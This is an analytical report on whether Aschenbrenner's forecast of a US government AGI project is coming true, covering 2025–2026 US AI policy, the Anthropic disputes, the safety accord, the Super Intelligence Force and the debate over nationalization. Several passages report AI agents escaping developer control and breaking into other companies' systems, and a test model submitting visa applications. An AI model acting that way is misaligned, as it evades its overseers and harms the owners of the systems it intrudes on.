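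The talks might also change how dangerous each side thinks a race would be. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). He had earlier suggested discussing how to handle uncontrollable agents, and how to keep AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). If American and Chinese researchers ran the same tests and saw the same models escape, their governments would find it harder to disagree about the danger. But if the models passed, both governments might feel safer racing.

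Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as US-China relations allowed. He said America is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump had said at the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested that leaving disputes over American chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. This is sensible for a first round of talks, but any agreement to hold back from superintelligence would eventually have to deal with chips, because inspectors would need to count them.

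## The prediction set against what the government did

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the Project would be under way by "late 26/27/28", a period that had only just started by December 2026. Nearly all of it falls within President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, so the forecast depends heavily on one administration. That administration has done a lot about AI, but very little of it has given the state control over what a frontier developer builds.

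### Manhattan Project talk in 2025

The day after his inauguration in January 2025, Trump announced Stargate at the White House. The scorecard *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes it as a four-year, $500 billion investment plan involving OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Both the money and the data centres were private. The scorecard also calls Stargate functionally a national security partnership presented as a commercial venture, which seems to give Aschenbrenner's prediction too much credit. Unlike a defence contractor's work for the Pentagon, Stargate was not ordered by anyone in government, and OpenAI decides what to train there.

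Stargate also expanded to the United Arab Emirates, where a branch with an eventual capacity of 5 gigawatts was under construction by 2026. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project there. In November 2025 the administration authorized the export of 70,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN. Officials who thought those chips were essential to America's most important weapon would probably have wanted to keep them in the country.

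In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2" about AI. The phrase had some substance, because his department runs Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, two laboratories that began as Manhattan Project sites. But it came with no budget and no authority over any company.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, had more substance. The order invoked the Manhattan Project and directed the Department of Energy's national laboratories to speed up science with AI. The government owns and funds those laboratories and controls who gets in, so the mission passes all four tests of a government project inside them. But its purpose is to use AI for science. A laboratory that uses Claude to look for a better battery material isn't building Claude's successor, which remains under Anthropic's control.

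Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that officials would use the term "Manhattan Project", as they did with Genesis. He expected them to become frightened first and then ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Instead, they adopted the term early, while fairly calm, and applied it to something other than an AGI project.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and Claude was the first AI model authorized on classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed the company to drop some of its limits on military use, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a step that courts found unlawful.

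The outcome of the dispute hardly supports Futurism's reading that Washington had stopped asking technology companies for what it wanted and had started taking it. The government owned no part of Anthropic, was one of its many customers, and tried and failed to make its reluctant chief executive comply. The dispute was also about how the military could use an existing model, not what the company should train next.

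Still, the episode supports one part of Aschenbrenner's case. He thought the US government would never let a company's chief executive decide what the military could do with a decisive weapon. In this milder version of that situation, officials turned to a wartime law almost immediately. They did so because a supplier had annoyed them, and they didn't need to believe superintelligence was near. Kevin Roose, co-host of the podcast Hard Fork, worried that people were living through an "early dress rehearsal" for the nationalization of AI companies.

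### The order that took Fable 5 offline

A few months later the government got its way with the same company. In June 2026 it used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, called Fable 5 the leading frontier model, and thought that officials had acted because of cybersecurity worries at home. On this account they chose export controls because nothing else available at short notice was as powerful. (An order about foreigners can work as a general ban if a company can't quickly tell which of its customers are foreign.)

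This is the closest the US government has come to being "at the helm". It could switch off the best model in the country, control its release and make Anthropic obey, all without owning a share of the company or spending any money. That still falls well short of a government AGI project, because the order gave officials no say over what Anthropic trained and wasn't meant to get AGI built.

In the Pentagon dispute, officials couldn't make Anthropic serve the military on their terms, but they could stop it from serving anybody. Stopping a company is generally easier than forcing it to cooperate, since a model is either available or it isn't, while an unwilling company can find many ways to do the job badly. The Project would need cooperation from several companies at once, and from researchers who can resign.

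Leicht's account also counts against Aschenbrenner's hope that government would take difficult decisions seriously. He described an executive branch that gathered evidence ad hoc, acted on personal loyalties and gave little thought to long-run consequences. America's allies lost access to the model too, and Leicht thought that nobody in Washington had seriously considered them. He is a commentator with strong views, and his description of how officials reached the decision is hard to check. But if it is even half right, it weakens the case for letting the same people decide whether to delay a training run.

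### Talks about a public stake

In the same month, newspapers reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and others about "partnerships" in which the government would acquire shares or receive some of the profits. Later reports put the possible stake in OpenAI at 5 per cent. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies.

If every share carries a vote, the other shareholders can outvote a holder of 5 per cent whenever they agree, while a holder of 50 per cent can block any decision put to a vote. The reported stake would therefore give the state some ownership and possibly some income, but no power over decisions unless it came with special rights, and no control over who sees the research.

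Kalash suggested that a company might like the idea because giving up a small stake could be cheaper than facing punitive regulation or a forced break-up later, and would let the company say that citizens shared in the profits. OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund for this purpose. On this view, a stake would help protect the company from the takeover that Aschenbrenner predicted.

### Whether the summer's incidents were the alarm

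Aschenbrenner's prediction depended on a frightening event, and one of his examples was AI "autonomously hacking critical systems". Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had escaped human control and broken into other companies' computers. These reports are close to his example, although most of the victims were companies rather than critical systems such as power stations. They also came at about the time he expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre, which was 2026 or 2027.

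The incidents frightened people who build AI. Amodei publicly asked for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The incidents also prompted the government to act, and within weeks it had a written agreement with the companies and a task force under the country's top intelligence official.

But the president, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising them. Aschenbrenner had assumed that a sufficiently scary demonstration would eventually alarm everyone. He may yet be right, because the president also played down Covid for weeks. So far, though, AI companies have expressed much more alarm than the White House, which is roughly the reverse of a government seizing control from reckless startups.

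The incidents also suggested a different remedy. If China had stolen model weights, an American project would have been the natural response. But these incidents involved agents that disobeyed their own developers, and people who worry about the technology itself are more likely to want inspections or a pause than a faster national effort.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the accord included independent audits and protections against AI entering systems it wasn't supposed to. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and on the same occasion supported a rapid expansion of data centres.

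The accord is voluntary, so a company that fails an outside audit can still release the model. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counted four layers of oversight in the accord, including internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards, and noted that the White House was considering making it legally binding.

On 3 December officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and agreed on deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed from a White House statement. By 31 December each company was to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models don't enter systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. By then the companies would also "aim to" have an independent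 board committee review whether they were complying.

Each company hires its own auditor, and its own directors judge the results. The government gets no ownership, pays nothing and can't overrule anyone. It does get somewhat better information, assuming the companies share what the auditors find. Aschenbrenner pointed to the voluntary commitments of 2023 as a model for how developers might "voluntarily" merge. Three years later, the companies have made another set of voluntary commitments, with more procedures for carrying them out, but they remain separate.

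### The Super Intelligence Force

We can't infer from the name of the government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whether officials expect AI to surpass people, even though the name sounds very much like the Project. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that aren't laws. The new term would therefore apply even to a chatbot that answers questions about passports on a federal website.

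Trump announced the Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, takes part from outside.

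The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It then had 120 days to say how the government should handle AI, so its deadline is about 12 February 2027. At its first meeting, it agreed to commission the president's science advisers to report on AI's risks, namely cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". It discussed no new laws or rules. The charter also calls for examining the harm that excessive regulation might do.

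The Force's most practical task is to build a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about hacks, breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Its leaders told the companies that late notification or a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But it isn't clear what the Force could do to a company that didn't report an incident, because it still has to study whether to make reporting compulsory.

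Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. He expects rules for AI to emerge from dialogue, and has pointed to how that agency and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both supervise private firms without taking them over. He also said that "the risk of not being first is high", a worry Aschenbrenner shares, but he seems to think the companies can be first without the government running them.

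A supporter of the prediction could compare the Force with Roosevelt's Advisory Committee on Uranium, which also looked weak. That committee first met in October 1939, and the full-scale effort to build a bomb began 26 months later, in December 1941. The same interval from October 2026 would end in December 2028, just inside Aschenbrenner's window. The comparison shows little more than that it is too early to dismiss the Force, because most government committees never lead to a major project, and Europe was already at war when the uranium committee first met.

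### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review (2026), the group will organize criminal and civil cases involving AI, keep prosecutors' work from conflicting, recommend priorities, and act as the department's contact with Clayton's Force. It will also take over the work of an AI task force the department announced in January, and advise on new laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division.

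When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they seek to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review found no separate requirement for the task force's approval, but thought the extra step would slow investigations down. It would also give a company's lawyers another group to make their case to.

The task force is partly meant to protect American AI from foreign governments and criminals, so it is relevant to the theft that worried Aschenbrenner. But prosecutors mostly act after a theft, and they can't require the vetted staff and guarded buildings he wanted in place beforehand.

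### What the state gained

| Action | Ownership | Power over decisions | Money | Control of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | None | None | Private | None |
| "Manhattan Project 2" | None | None | None | None |
| Genesis Mission | Laboratories it already owned | Its own research only | Public | Its own laboratories |
| Dispute with Anthropic | None | Tried to change terms of use and failed | A customer's payments | None that was new |
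| Fable 5 order | None | Could stop a release | None | Could cut off users |
| OpenAI stake, if agreed | About 5% | None without special rights | Possibly a share of profits | None |
| White House accord | None | None | None | Perhaps some audit results |
| Super Intelligence Force | None | None yet | None for building AI | Reports of incidents |
| Justice Department task force | None | Only through court cases | None for building AI | What investigators can obtain |

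No government action in the table combines power over a frontier developer's training with an effort to build AGI. The Genesis Mission is publicly funded and controlled but includes no frontier developer, while the Fable 5 order applied to a frontier developer but gave the government only a veto. Even together, these actions don't amount to an AGI project, because a veto and a separate science programme don't put anyone in charge of building AGI.

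They do add up to more government involvement than in 2024. A supporter of Aschenbrenner could reasonably say that the state has moved in his direction on nearly every measure except money. The evidence so far better fits Convergence Analysis's prediction of soft nationalization, in which the government accumulates means of control over AI developers. But even that prediction required those controls to cover the developers' important decisions. Of the items in the table, only the Fable 5 order has done this, and only for a time.

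### Scoring the predictions

| What he predicted | His date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A terrifying demonstration of AI | Before the Project | Partly met: agents broke into companies, but the president wasn't persuaded |
| A frightened Washington asks if it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026 or 2027 | Partly met: an advisory commission asked for one in 2024, and officials like the name |
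| A stir over Chinese infiltration of AI developers | None given | Unmet: the public scandal involved a chip maker |
| Leading developers merge | By 2028 | Not yet due; no sign of it |
| Congress appropriates trillions | By 2028 | Not yet due; no sign of it |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due; no sign of it |
| Democracies form a coalition | By 2028 | Not yet due; moving the wrong way |
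| Some form of government AGI project | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due; earliest date missed |

None of these predictions has fully come true. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which rated his technology and energy forecasts highly, reached much the same conclusion about his political ones. It found no merger, no trillions, no coalition, and no use of the Defense Production Act for a national project, but called this verdict provisional because the deadlines hadn't passed.

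The prediction is not yet due, but that doesn't help it much, because some of the steps it describes take longer than others. Executives could announce a merger in an afternoon, and Congress approved trillions of dollars for Covid in weeks. Researchers could move to an existing military base fairly quickly, but a data centre safe from Chinese sabotage might take years to build. A project that hasn't begun by the end of 2027 would therefore probably have to use the companies' existing data centres. If the prediction comes true on time, the project will likely be improvised.

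The coalition part of Aschenbrenner's argument has fared worst. He wanted America's allies to join a common effort and share in its decisions. In May 2025 the administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden government's scheme for deciding which countries could buy how many chips. In December 2025 it said that Nvidia could sell powerful chips to China if the government got 25 per cent of the revenue. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* concluded that security policy had become transactional and that Washington treated its partners as sources of leverage.

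In an essay after the Fable 5 order, Leicht outlined a coalition of democracies that would build frontier AI without the United States. He considered the European Union, Canada and Australia the most likely members, and thought Britain, Japan and South Korea were probably too dependent on America to be reliable ones. He said readers could take the essay as either a plan or a demonstration that the idea is hopeless. Even discussion of such a coalition among America's allies is a bad sign for the prediction. But the three countries he doubted are the ones whose AI talent and chip suppliers Aschenbrenner most wanted, so an American coalition is still possible if Washington decides it wants one.

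The closest the espionage prediction has come to being fulfilled is the allegation that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a spy. President Trump said the FBI was investigating, but the public evidence doesn't establish that she was one. *The CEO and the Spy* (Higdon, 2026) uses the allegation to argue that leaving such powerful technology to companies puts military matters beyond democratic control, an argument Aschenbrenner also makes.

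Yet according to *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, Trump then personally intervened with Nvidia's board, Huang returned as chief executive, and the company's shares rose by nearly 30 per cent. If this account is right, a spy scandal led the president to rescue the head of a private company. It also suggests that he could influence who ran the world's most important chip maker without a stake, contract or order. That power was real but personal, and he used it to restore the company's previous leadership.

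### The argument over nationalization

In 2024, the people discussing nationalization of the AI companies were mostly readers of *Situational Awareness*. By late 2026, chief executives, senators and columnists were arguing about it, often for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence.

Altman said during the Pentagon dispute that it had long seemed to him "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this didn't look very likely on the current trajectory. Casey Newton, Roose's co-host, thought that Altman didn't want nationalization, at least for the moment, and that an agreement between OpenAI and the government might relieve the pressure for it. Both could be true, since Altman could think that a competent state should build AGI without wanting to hand his company to the current one.

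Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned the industry that it was inviting nationalization by threatening office jobs while refusing to help the military, and Musk agreed. Karp has an interest in urging other companies to work with the military, because Palantir sells it software. But his account is worth considering because the takeover he describes might happen without AGI. Voters who had lost their jobs and generals who had been refused help would make a powerful alliance against a few unpopular companies.

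If Karp is right, the government could take control for reasons that Aschenbrenner hardly discussed. It might then have no interest in racing to superintelligence, and could instead order the companies to serve the Pentagon and protect jobs. Aschenbrenner would then have predicted the takeover correctly, but not the reason for it.

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes or profit-sharing. This report uses "soft nationalization" to mean nearly the opposite, control without ownership. Thierer mainly argues that people discover which ideas work through competition. If the government part-owned an AI company, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve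 support, and nobody knows this in advance. He prefers to address the dangers through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

That is a strong argument about most technologies, including AI as people use it today. It is weaker as a reply to Aschenbrenner, who also says he would almost never want heavy government involvement in industry but makes an exception for something like a weapon of mass destruction. The benefits of competition don't justify private nuclear arsenals, so the disagreement is about whether AI is, or soon will be, comparable to such a weapon. Thierer also notes that calls for nationalization grew after ChatGPT appeared and again after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate release. That pattern supports Aschenbrenner's prediction that more frightening models would make a government takeover more thinkable.

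In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues from the left that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that society can't leave to oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at risk. He attacks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which he treats as permission for models to hurt fewer. A threshold for government action isn't really permission, but he has a point that Anthropic was helping to choose the threshold for its own regulation.

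Ackerman and Aschenbrenner agree that private executives shouldn't control a weapon, but they mistrust the executives for rather different reasons. Ackerman's concern about jobs and freedom would be hard to satisfy with a secret laboratory run by the intelligence agencies. Public ownership of a company that everyone uses differs from state command of a military programme, even if both begin with the same vote in Congress.

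In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick mocked Republicans who had called Democrats socialists for years and were now happy for the government to take stakes in private companies. Their inconsistency doesn't show whether the stakes are a bad idea, but it does show that the old party positions are a poor guide to who would support a government project.

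In *AI's power boom needs a public safeguard*, Kim describes a middle position modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that produces electricity in much of the American South. During the First World War, President Wilson began building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make explosives. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, promising cheap fertilizer and a million jobs. Congress eventually turned him down, and the dam became part of the Authority. Advocates now want public bodies to help manage computing power, electricity and data, and AI models for uses such as codebreaking and national defence. Other proposals would give citizens non-voting shares, or give governments golden shares with a veto when public safety is in danger.

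The history is an appealing but imperfect precedent for AI, because Ford was trying to buy something the government had built and Congress only had to refuse. To create a similar authority for AI, Congress would have to buy or take data centres from companies worth trillions of dollars, or build its own. A golden share looks more practical because it would let the companies keep their data centres and still let officials overrule a chief executive in an emergency. Like the Fable 5 order, it would give the government a power to stop companies, but in a more orderly way.

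### What the Democrats could change

Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, have complained that the administration's measures are too weak. Representative Lori Trahan said that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or just be a public relations exercise.

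The easiest step for Democrats is to investigate. Committee chairs could make executives testify about the summer's incidents and ask what the government's talks about stakes involved. The Force's report is due about six weeks after the new Congress meets, so they will soon have something definite to support or attack.

Making the accord's audits compulsory, or requiring companies to report incidents, would need a law. Trump could veto it, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him, but they could attach the rules to a bill he wants, such as the annual defence bill. The two sides may also be able to agree, since the White House has considered making the accord binding and the Force is already studying compulsory reporting. They might also agree on public stakes in the AI companies, which Sanders and some of Trump's officials want, though they are very far apart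 on how large the stakes should be.

All of this would increase the state's power over frontier developers, mostly through regulation. A Democratic majority has less reason to vote for the Project itself, because Congress would have to appropriate trillions of dollars for it and Trump would direct it until January 2029. Aschenbrenner wrote that the government would be needed "regardless of the Administration", and trusted courts and Congress to keep it in check. But a member who fears what Trump might do with an automated army would be reluctant to give him the most powerful AI in the world, however worried that member was about China or Sam Altman.
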